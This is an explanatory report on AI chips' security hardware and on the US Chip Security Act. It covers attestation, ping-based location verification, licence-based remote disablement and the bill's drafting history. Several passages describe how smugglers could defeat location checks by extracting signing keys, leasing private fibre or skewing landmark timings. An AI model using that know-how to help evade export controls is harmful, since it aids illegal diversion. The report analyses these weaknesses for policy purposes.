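# Chipmaker and customer resistance to using AI chips' security hardware for government control

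## What the security hardware does now, and what government control would add

Recent AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, carry a small security system. It lets the owner, or a customer who rents the chip through a cloud service, confirm that the chip is genuine and runs its maker's unaltered firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. Since 2025 US lawmakers have proposed using this system, or software built on it, to check where exported chips are, and some researchers would go further, to chips that an outside party could stop or slow. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, answers with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the main US bill, such as CAIS Action Fund in *The Chip Security Act*, reply that its text requires none of these. Chinese officials suspect that the chips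 already have such functions. In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, met with Nvidia over "serious security issues" with a chip called the H20. The CAC cited American experts on location tracking and remote shutdown, according to a news report relayed in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls behind the dispute. The most capable AI chips fall under its control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, and sellers need a BIS licence to ship them to China. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip with reduced performance, so that it could keep selling there under the rules. In January 2026 BIS issued a new licensing policy for sales of the stronger H200 to China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),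 a think tank, analyses that policy in a memo on its *Compute Policy* page.

Controlled chips are still being diverted, meaning moved to places or users that their licences do not allow. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this diversion "indisputable". The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for detecting it. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026), and in November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, the NDAA (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia took a partial step on its own on 1 December, when it announced that certain cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify their chips' identity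 and location (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

### How a chip proves what it is

A server chip passes through many hands between the factory and the rack. The buyer cannot see whether somebody replaced its firmware on the way, and a customer who rents it from a cloud company never sees the chip. The root of trust, a small block of circuitry and keys, guards against tampering by checking the first firmware to run, and every later security check depends on it.

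The checks use digital signatures. The signer uses a secret private key to sign some data. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the data has not been altered since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors and accelerators. CHIPS Alliance (2025) maintains its specification, which lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon and finishes its start-up work in under 200 milliseconds.

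At the factory, the vendor burns a scrambled 512-bit random seed into fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only Caliptra's circuitry can unscramble the seed, which it does at power-on for just long enough to derive a key pair. This key pair is the device's permanent identity, and the private key never leaves the Caliptra block. The vendor's certificate authority signs a certificate for the public key, so anyone who trusts the vendor can recognise the device. The identity can't be renewed, and the certificate's template gives an expiry date of 31 December 9999.

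When the chip starts, it first runs the boot ROM, code built into the silicon that no update can change. The ROM fetches the first piece of changeable firmware, checks its signature and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. This hash is called a *measurement*. The ROM combines the measurement with the device's secret to derive a new key pair. The first firmware does the same for the main (runtime) firmware, so the running chip's key depends on all the firmware loaded during startup. If someone installs altered firmware, the chip will have different keys, and its certificates will record the difference. Switching on the debugging functions also changes the keys, because those functions can expose a customer's raw data to an operator.

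The last step is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying itself and the firmware it is running. An outside party, the *verifier*, follows the chain of certificates from the running firmware back to the vendor and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they differ, the verifier knows not to trust the chip, but the chip may still compute normally.

The vendor must sign Caliptra's firmware, and the owner signs it too. If the chip's fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's key, Caliptra will not boot firmware unless it has both signatures, so an owner who uses this option can veto new Caliptra firmware. Owners can also burn their own random data into a chip when it arrives, which gives it a second identity. This protects against theft in the supply chain. In one of the two manufacturing methods, a machine outside the chip generates the seed for the first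 identity, and somebody who copied the seed there could later impersonate the device. They still could not derive the identity that the owner added.

### Nvidia's version, and whom it protects

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, now the most common type of AI chip) use the same ideas in a mostly closed design. Firmware authentication came with the V100, and Nvidia says the on-chip root of trust and measured and attested start-up arrived with the Hopper generation. The H20, the chip sold to China, belongs to that generation, and Nvidia's release notes list it with the H100 and H200 as supporting the company's confidential computing mode. In principle, attestation can therefore do everything on the H20 that it can do on the chips sold to American cloud companies.

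The fullest outside account comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University and who intercepted the traffic between an H100 and its software. At manufacture each GPU receives a Device Identity Key, fused into the silicon, and a certificate that leads back to Nvidia. At start-up the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an Attestation Key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. A customer's check then runs roughly as follows:

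1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, or *nonce*, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. (This step appears in a developer's outline on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*)
2. It collects five certificates, from the Attestation Key up to Nvidia's root, and puts its own copy of the root certificate in place of the one supplied, in case the driver software is compromised.
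3. It asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. It requests the attestation report, checks the signature, and compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start confidential work. If something does not, the sensible customer sends it no data.

The goal of these protections, according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), is to stop the host, meaning the cloud operator's own system, from reading or altering a tenant's code and data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the newer Blackwell chips protect the tenant's prompts, the generated text and the AI model's weights, both in memory and on the links between chips. The tenant gets a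 guarantee against the operator, and the operator who bought the chip gets one against whoever handled it earlier. Neither guarantee covers denial of service, since an operator can always cut the power, or sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the silicon.

The identity key is stored in the chip, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says it is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. Nvidia holds the root certificate and the key that signs firmware, and its GPUs run only firmware with that signature. The white paper describes no equivalent of the owner's signature in Caliptra. Nvidia usually bundles part of the firmware with the driver, so an owner can decline an update by not installing the new driver, but cannot write replacement firmware. Nvidia also supplies the reference values and the list of revoked certificates,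 so it decides which firmware counts as good and which chips count as genuine.

Customers have accepted this considerable power, but it only affects whether a chip is trusted. If Nvidia revoked an H100's certificate, a tenant's verifier would reject the chip for confidential work, but an owner who did not care about attestation could keep training models on it. No government holds any of the keys.

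### Where the chip is

An attestation report does not include the chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's mechanisms verify the device and its firmware but do not address where the machine is. Nvidia does get some indication of location when customers use its online verification service, which collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity, according to its privacy notice. An IP address is weak evidence of location, though, because traffic can pass through a proxy in another country.

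Satellite positioning is also unreliable. GPS signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal on which most later work draws, cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. The report instead proposes timing a chip's replies. No message can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the computer it is replying to.

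Ping-based location verification, in its simplest form, needs a server at a known place, usually called a landmark, and a chip with a private key. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which tells it that this chip and no other has answered, and then turns the time into a distance. The message has gone out and back, so the distance is at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal:

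*d* ≤ (*t* ÷ 2) × *v*

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose a buyer in Singapore has a licence for a batch of chips, and a landmark server in the city gets a signed reply from one of them 4 ms after sending a challenge. That allows 2 ms each way, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, the challenge and the reply would each take at least 13 ms, so no reply could arrive over fibre in under 26 ms. A 4 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a slower reply would not prove that the chip is there.

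The result is a fairly coarse circle. A 400 km radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and a good part of Sumatra. This may not matter much for export controls, since officials want to know whether a chip is in China and have little interest in its exact location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". The exchange does not need to access the data that the chip is processing.

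### Why delay works in one direction only

An owner can easily slow the reply to the server by holding the message or routing it through another continent. The delay makes the circle larger, so a chip in Singapore can look as if it might be in Shenzhen. A smuggler needs a faster reply, to make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it is in Singapore. The random number makes this difficult, because the chip cannot sign a challenge before it arrives. A relay in Singapore does not help if the key is in Shenzhen, because the relay must still send the challenge to the key and wait for the signature.

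Ordinary congestion, which is common on the internet, has the same effect as deliberate delay. IAPS gives two examples using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. The one-way time from a data centre in Tokyo was 4.665 ms, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and excludes China. From Shanghai it was 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,360 km away. A chip in Shanghai therefore fails to prove that it is in Japan, as intended, but a chip that really is in Japan could fail too if its connection were bad. Some routes are much worse. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far. A slow reply is therefore hardly evidence of a chip's location, though it can be a reason to look further, while a fast reply is strong evidence. IAPS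 proposes a hard limit, beyond which the verifier treats the location as unproved.

The limit's reliability depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Radio and laser links can carry a signal faster than fibre, at up to nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a reply from Shenzhen could reach Singapore in a little over 17 ms, still far more than 4 ms. But for the Tokyo chip, using the vacuum speed raises the limit from 933 km to about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai. IAPS thought so strict a standard would likely fail many chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time. Adding landmarks closer to the chips would help, but it would cost money.

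A different error is to set the limit by what internet traffic normally does. If packets from Shenzhen usually took 60 ms, say, a careless verifier might accept anything in Singapore under 40. A smuggler could then lease a strand of private fibre, avoid the usual detours and answer in 30. IAPS estimated the price of such a strand at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is small beside the value of a large cluster. The private line does not beat the physical limit. It removes the slack that the verifier had mistaken for distance. (Time for signing raises the same problem in miniature: each millisecond that the server allows for it adds 100 km to where the chip could be.)

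The method is less reliable for locating a chip than for ruling out a country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier can draw circles around several landmarks and calculate the chip's most likely position. But an owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks and not others. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and another in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved it by about 700 km. Ruling out a country requires only a prompt reply to one trustworthy server nearby, so most proposals to use the method against smuggling are limited to that.

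All of this assumes that the signing key stays inside the chip. If somebody extracts the key, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer the landmark in 4 ms while the GPU works in Shenzhen, and the check will wrongly place the GPU near Singapore. To address this risk, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead. In small-scale tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Attestation is designed to protect a tenant from an operator who might tamper with a machine, but not to withstand expert physical attacks. A location check has to work against the chip's owner, who has the chip in hand, can take as long as needed, and may be able to use a laboratory.

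### What a location check would need

Government control would add little new hardware, if any. Avellar and Grunewald expect that a firmware update could be enough. Each chip would need a secret key in secure storage, a narrow interface for answering challenges, and software to communicate with the landmarks. Engineers have already built a rudimentary prototype on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This is well above the guess in the 2024 IAPS report of less than $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. Someone must also keep a register of where each chip is supposed to be, so that measured distances can be checked against it.

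However precise the check is, it works only when a chip is powered on and connected to a network. It cannot detect diversion between the port and the data centre until somebody plugs the chip in, and a smuggler's customer can keep the chip offline even then. A missing response is suspicious only if the rules require chips to report. This is one reason CSET pairs ping-based verification with physical inspections. It judges that combination the most feasible option, and adds that the combination's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention.

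The proposals differ on who would send the pings. IAPS presented the method as a way for owners to make claims about their chips that others can verify, and denied that it would allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring". Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, BIS would ask the exporter or the end user to start the exchange, on servers that the chipmaker runs. CSET would prefer that a certified third party run them, to avoid conflicts of interest. The choice doesn't affect the location calculation, but it may matter to the owner. In each version, someone outside the company that owns the chips learns roughly where they are but gains no means of stopping them.

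### Permission that runs out

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip from outside its owner's control. Critics call the mechanism a kill switch, which suggests that somebody in Washington would send a shutdown command. That would be a poor design, because the command has to reach the chip, and an owner who expects it can block the message or disconnect the machine.

In the designs that researchers take most seriously, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and the licence expires. Engineers call this principle a dead man's switch. The chip generates a nonce (a number used only once) and sends it to the licensing authority with its identity. The authority signs a licence that contains the nonce and a limit, which could be a date or an amount of computing. The chip checks the signature with a public key installed at the factory, and the nonce prevents the owner from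 reusing an old licence. A protected counter runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives. The authority can disable a chip by declining to renew its licence. Disconnecting the chip from the network does not keep it running, because it still needs a new licence.

The idea predates the present bill. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an early outline in *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would confirm that the firmware was valid and up to date and, "where applicable", that the operating licence was too. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the control into the chip's circuitry,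 and follows earlier work by the same researchers on a firmware version that would use existing security hardware and be quicker to deploy. The off-switch is intended for theft and diversion, and for emergencies such as the discovery that a common way of training AI produces dangerous systems. The paper adds that a chip could require signatures from several parties before it runs, so that no single government controlled it.

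A chip can also be disabled because of where it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* raises the possibility of a chip that works out its own position and restricts itself in a forbidden area. The IAPS report compares this "region locking" to printers that reject cartridges from another part of the world, and mentions the milder penalty of slowing the chip's data exchange with its neighbours. An authority could also renew licences only for chips that had passed a recent location check. A buyer might understandably regard the check as a step towards an off switch, even though a law can require location checks without requiring a way to disable the chip.

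An Nvidia GPU already runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and in confidential computing mode it does not run programs until attestation succeeds. Requiring a valid signature before a chip will work is therefore a smaller technical step than it sounds. But the tenant currently chooses whether to use confidential mode and judges the attestation result, and signed firmware does not expire once loaded. A renewable licence would give that judgement to someone else and require the owner to seek approval repeatedly. It would also create a new point of failure, because a long enough outage of the licensing service would stop every chip that depends on it.

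| Function | What it reuses | What it adds | Who gains power over the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, as chips have it today | Fused identity key, signed firmware, measurements | Nothing | Owners and tenants gain a check on the supply chain and the operator. The maker decides which firmware and which chips pass. |
| Ping-based location verification | Identity key or a similar secret, signed replies, the maker's firmware updates | Software for timed challenges, landmark servers, a register of permitted locations | Whoever runs the servers and the register learns roughly where the chip is, and cannot stop it. |
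| Remote disablement by renewable licence | Root of trust and signature checks | A licensing key outside the owner's hands, a protected counter, a gate on computing | Whoever holds the licensing key can stop or slow the chip by withholding a signature. |

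## The Chip Security Act and its supporters' case

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, took up the House version. Outside Congress its supporters include FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, and CAIS Action Fund, the political affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Their concerns differ, but both groups broadly argue that export controls depend heavily on what buyers declare about themselves, and that almost nobody checks on a chip once it has left the country. They say a mechanism for checking would catch some of the smuggling and let Washington approve sales that it now refuses. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes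 a shorter version of the argument from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

### How much smuggling there is

The month Cotton introduced the bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed its premise, telling reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, however, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

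Huang kept one reservation, saying he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send the chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Even if he is right, later buyers could send them there. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, which sell to cloud firms and resellers, some of whom sell again. A check on the chip itself would help because it does not depend on knowing who the later buyers are.

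The number of chips smuggled is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security produced the best-known estimate in June 2025, which is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies on reported deals and other indirect evidence, because nobody can count smuggled goods directly. Quoting only the median leaves out how wide the range is, and the figures are now two years old.

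In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One of the three was a co-founder of the company. The prosecutors did not charge the company itself. They allege that a firm in Southeast Asia was the nominal buyer of about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. A server with eight of the best GPUs costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $510 million would buy between 8,000 and 14,000 GPUs. If the allegation is right, a single scheme moved about as many chips in those weeks as the think tank's lowest figure for all of 2024. The low end of its range therefore looks too low, at least for 2025.

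How the alleged scheme passed inspection may matter more for the bill than the amounts involved. Prosecutors say the defendants set out dummy servers for auditors to count, with serial-number labels from the real machines, which were already gone. An auditor who counts boxes and reads labels can't detect that. Asking each chip to sign a fresh challenge would expose the dummies, because they contain no chip and so have no key to sign with. The case is a good argument for checking chips cryptographically, whether over the network or with an inspector in the room, but a weaker one for the current bill, which would let the Commerce Department rely on periodic audits alone.

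Audits also depend on the export control officers BIS stations abroad to visit buyers and check that goods are where they are licensed to be. In 2025, according to the same think tank, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even if that officer visited two sites every week and checked only AI chips, the officer would make only about a hundred visits a year in a region full of new data centres, and a smuggler would have months between visits. A network of landmark servers, by contrast, could challenge every connected chip every day.

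Location checks would not catch some Chinese use of American chips, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet is where its licence says it should be. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by complaining about both smuggling and Chinese developers who use advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Congress is dealing with remote access in other bills.

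### The promise of more exports

Supporters present the check as a way to sell more chips as well as to stop smugglers. They argue that an official reviewing an application to ship 20,000 GPUs to a new cloud company in Malaysia has to guess whether the chips will stay there. If the chips move on, the official may never find out, so refusal is the only real safeguard and doubtful applications fail. If the official could expect to learn of a diversion within days, it would be reasonable to approve the first shipment and decide on the next one based on what happened to the first.

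The idea appears in the preamble to an early version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a 15 July 2025 proposal to replace the whole text. The preamble, which is not binding, refers to "increased flexibility in export controls" and "streamlined and larger shipments" to friendly countries. The draft also directed the Commerce Department to develop incentives for companies that adopted stronger mechanisms, possibly including faster licensing.

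The version that Huizenga filed in June 2026 omits both the preamble and the mention of faster licensing. It keeps a duty to report to Congress any recommendations for loosening the rules on chips that carry the mechanisms. The argument for more exports is plausible, and officials may well act on it, but a chipmaker would have to adopt the mechanisms first and then trust the department to allow more exports.

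### How the bill changed between 2025 and 2026

The bill as introduced was much more demanding than later versions. The July 2025 draft shows the deleted wording alongside the new. The original would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that exporters have every covered chip "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms. The Secretary would also have had to study ways to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of the chips, then require whichever seemed appropriate as a second round of measures.

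The list of things to study included workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The latter phrase strongly suggests remote disablement. The bill did not require a kill switch, and any critics who said in the spring of 2025 that it did were exaggerating. But under the bill, the Commerce Department would have had to study something similar and impose it if the findings supported it.

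By July the drafters had removed workload verification and the modification of functionality, narrowed the aim from hindering unauthorised use to detecting diversion, and extended the first deadline to a year. They also replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by", which could also cover measures that are not in the chip or attached to it, such as a guard, a locked room or an annual stocktaking. The new definition of a chip security mechanism likewise listed on-site audits and company certifications alongside pings.

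Huizenga tried to attach this softer version to the defence bill Congress was preparing in 2025. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) kept the one-year deadline and the duty to impose later enhancements. It is a discussion draft that still contains the drafters' queries, including one beside the power to keep a record of chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Congress passed the bill without the measure.

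The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision of the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement: within a year, every covered chip sent abroad must have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification", "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether somebody has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Earlier versions required verification of the chip's location, whereas the committee's version requires only verification of whether such a diversion has occurred. Timed messages are best suited to this narrower check.

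Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, wants the bill to be stricter. Rehman argues that "periodic" inspections would give owners time to move things before the inspectors arrive, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The alleged dummy servers make this argument look stronger. Rehman also finds the deadlines far too long and suspects industry pressure, but the deadlines are upper limits and the Commerce Department could act sooner.

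The fourth version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026 and written for the current defence bill. The committee's version required the mechanisms to verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable"; this one requires them to do so "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary has already sent to Congress. The department would thus write the report that limits its own duty. The Secretary could recommend strict checks, or could recommend a yearly audit and have no obligation to go further.

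| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| What they must establish | Location | Location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Stronger measures later | Secretary must require those judged appropriate | Secretary must require those judged appropriate | Secretary may require those judged appropriate |
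| Whom the department can oblige to supply records | Licence holders | Licence holders | Almost anyone in the supply chain, including designers and distributors |

### What the June 2026 amendment would require

The amendment covers chips and computers under the control numbers for advanced AI hardware, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. It would apply to exports to every foreign country, including allies, but not to chips inside the United States. A "destination of concern" is any country on the State Department's arms-embargo list, which includes China, or any other country that the Secretary adds.

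Four kinds of mechanism would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification, using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or a combination, that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

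The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", meaning assurances by a business rather than the signed reports that chips produce about themselves. A company based in the United States, its subsidiary, or another firm that the Secretary considers reliable can give one. The American company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The references to repair and disposal are new since 2025, and they close a loophole that would let a dishonest owner write off working GPUs as scrap and sell them.

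The requirements can differ by region and company. The department could accept a statement from Microsoft about its data centres in Ireland but demand pings from a two-year-old reseller in Malaysia, or it could require only the same light audit everywhere. People who support or oppose the Chip Security Act because of ping-based verification are therefore judging it on a measure that it permits but that may never be adopted.

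The Secretary must begin an assessment on the day of enactment, consulting the industry, security specialists and academics, and report to Congress within 210 days. Proposed rules are due within 270 days, and final rules within a year. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposed rules in September and the final rules in December.

Whatever the department requires at that stage must use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so the engineering dispute over feasibility is also a legal one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, has called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If that were correct, pings might fail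 the test, leaving only audits and company statements in the first round. Foster's account of what Nvidia told him in private suggests otherwise, as does Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence requirement, which the company introduced "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Having adopted the tool before enactment, Nvidia would find it awkward to argue that checking locations with software was not yet feasible.

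The final rule may also require companies to notify BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed away from a destination of concern. The amendment gives them reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first. They would need that time if the department chose pings, because a slow connection can cause a false alarm. Attempts to disable or spoof a mechanism would count as evidence of tampering. Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that governs BIS's work. Wilful violations of that law carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

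### A record of every exported chip

The Secretary could keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". Any location check needs such a record to compare its results with. The bill has included this power from the beginning. The 2025 versions let the department demand information only from holders of a licence or similar authorisation. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export of a covered chip, so Nvidia would have to supply information about its products even where another company had exported them.

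A full register would probably help investigators more than any single location check. A chip can pass through three shell companies, and an investigator has to obtain each company's papers in turn. With a register, the investigator could use the serial number to look up the last declared owner. A foreign government would then hold an up-to-date list of the machines that owner uses to train its models, even if the department never sent a ping. The amendment applies the existing confidentiality rules for export-control information, so the public would generally not see the entries. It also directs the Secretary to clarify how the rules can work in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws, and to be flexible where those laws make it necessary.

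The record is optional, like much else in the amendment, because the Secretary "may" maintain one but doesn't have to. A department with few staff could leave the records with the exporters and ask for them when it became suspicious.

### The competitiveness waiver

The amendment addresses the fear of lost sales with a waiver. Each year the Secretary must assess how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. The Secretary could then suspend any of the section's requirements after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that the department's other export-control powers have failed to deal with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and give Congress 30 days' notice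 with a detailed quantitative analysis.

Under the 2025 drafts, the Secretary first had to issue a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. If the rule did not solve the problem, a waiver could follow after seven days' notice to Congress. The current version drops the requirement to issue that rule and lengthens the notice period.

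The waiver might come too late to protect chipmakers. To grant it, the Secretary would have to show that foreign chips were already present in sufficient volume and that other measures had not dealt with them. By then, buyers might have rebuilt their software around a competitor's hardware, and a waiver would not quickly bring them back. Supporters can reply that if a forecast of lost sales were enough, the waiver would be available every year, since a company can always forecast lost sales. Both points seem right, and the drafters have chosen to accept the risk of acting late.

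### The kill-switch clause

Supporters rely most heavily on a clause near the end of the amendment when they answer Nvidia's slogan. Under it, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. Geofencing here means making a chip behave differently depending on where it is. The clause also covers mandating a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

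The clause was in the text by 15 July 2025, two months after the bill's introduction and about two weeks before the CAC met with Nvidia over the H20, so it did not begin as a response to Beijing. It may be slightly older. The July draft, which shows deletions and additions together, marks the paragraph with both "e" and its new letter, "f", which suggests that an earlier working draft already had a similar rule. The drafters added the clause at about the time they were removing the study of how to modify the functionality of stolen chips, and the two changes make sense together.

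CAIS Action Fund and other supporters are right that the bill does not require a kill switch. Huizenga's amendment does not forbid one either, although some people may read the clause that way. "Direct" means order. If a landlord writes to an agent that "nothing in this letter directs you to change the locks", the agent has no duty to change them but may do so if the tenancy agreement allows it.

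The difference matters mainly because the section gives the Secretary discretion. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary must assess whether the mechanisms need enhancements. The assessment must consider ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate "for the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. An off-switch is a method of preventing unauthorised use. If the Secretary decides an enhanced mechanism is appropriate, the department "may" require it on exported chips within two years of completing the assessment. For a law enacted in December 2026, the first assessment would be due by the end of 2028. On a natural reading, the last annual assessment could support new requirements until the end of 2033.

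The 2025 versions used the word "shall", which required the Secretary to impose any enhancement that the assessment supported, and the clause on what the section directs made clear that this duty did not extend to kill switches. The June 2026 amendment changed "shall" to "may", presumably as a concession to companies that did not want automatic new mandates. Because the section now permits further requirements rather than directing them, the clause has much less to restrain. The change makes further requirements of any kind less likely, but it leaves a kill-switch requirement, the one critics fear most, to the Secretary's judgement.

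A chipmaker's lawyer could reasonably reply that the power is to enhance mechanisms for verifying whether a chip has been diverted, and a switch that stops the chip would not do that. Congress has also named kill switches and geofencing as things it did not mean to order, so it would be odd to read a general phrase about unauthorised use as permitting them. The amendment also requires the Secretary to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing enhanced mechanisms, and to analyse their effect on performance and the new vulnerabilities they might introduce. These arguments might well persuade a cautious Secretary, but they would be harder to bring before a judge, because the amendment adopts section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. The dispute would probably take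 place inside the department and in Congress.

The clause also does not affect powers that come from elsewhere. It refers only to "this section", and another item in the same list preserves the enforcement authority that the Secretary and other agency heads have under any other law. BIS can already attach conditions to an export licence. If it has the legal power today to make some sale conditional on a particular security feature, it would keep that power after enactment. Neither the clause nor the bill's defeat would protect buyers from a kill switch imposed through a licence.

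Two smaller wording changes since 2025 also loosen the clause. One is the addition of "meaningfully". The July and August drafts did not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, and the June 2026 version says "meaningfully undermine". There is a sensible reason for the adverb, since almost any new firmware adds some code that an attacker could study, and an opponent could have used the absolute wording against even a well-designed ping. But the amendment doesn't say how much weakening is meaningful, and the department that wants the mechanism would be the first to decide.

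The other change replaced the 2025 clause's reference to a "hardware-based" location check with a reference to one that requires physical changes to hardware. A ping signed with a key that the maker has already fused into the chip needs no new circuitry but is arguably hardware-based, so under the old wording a company could have argued that the bill did not direct the Secretary to require it. The new wording removes that argument and makes the security hardware already in the chips the obvious thing to build on.

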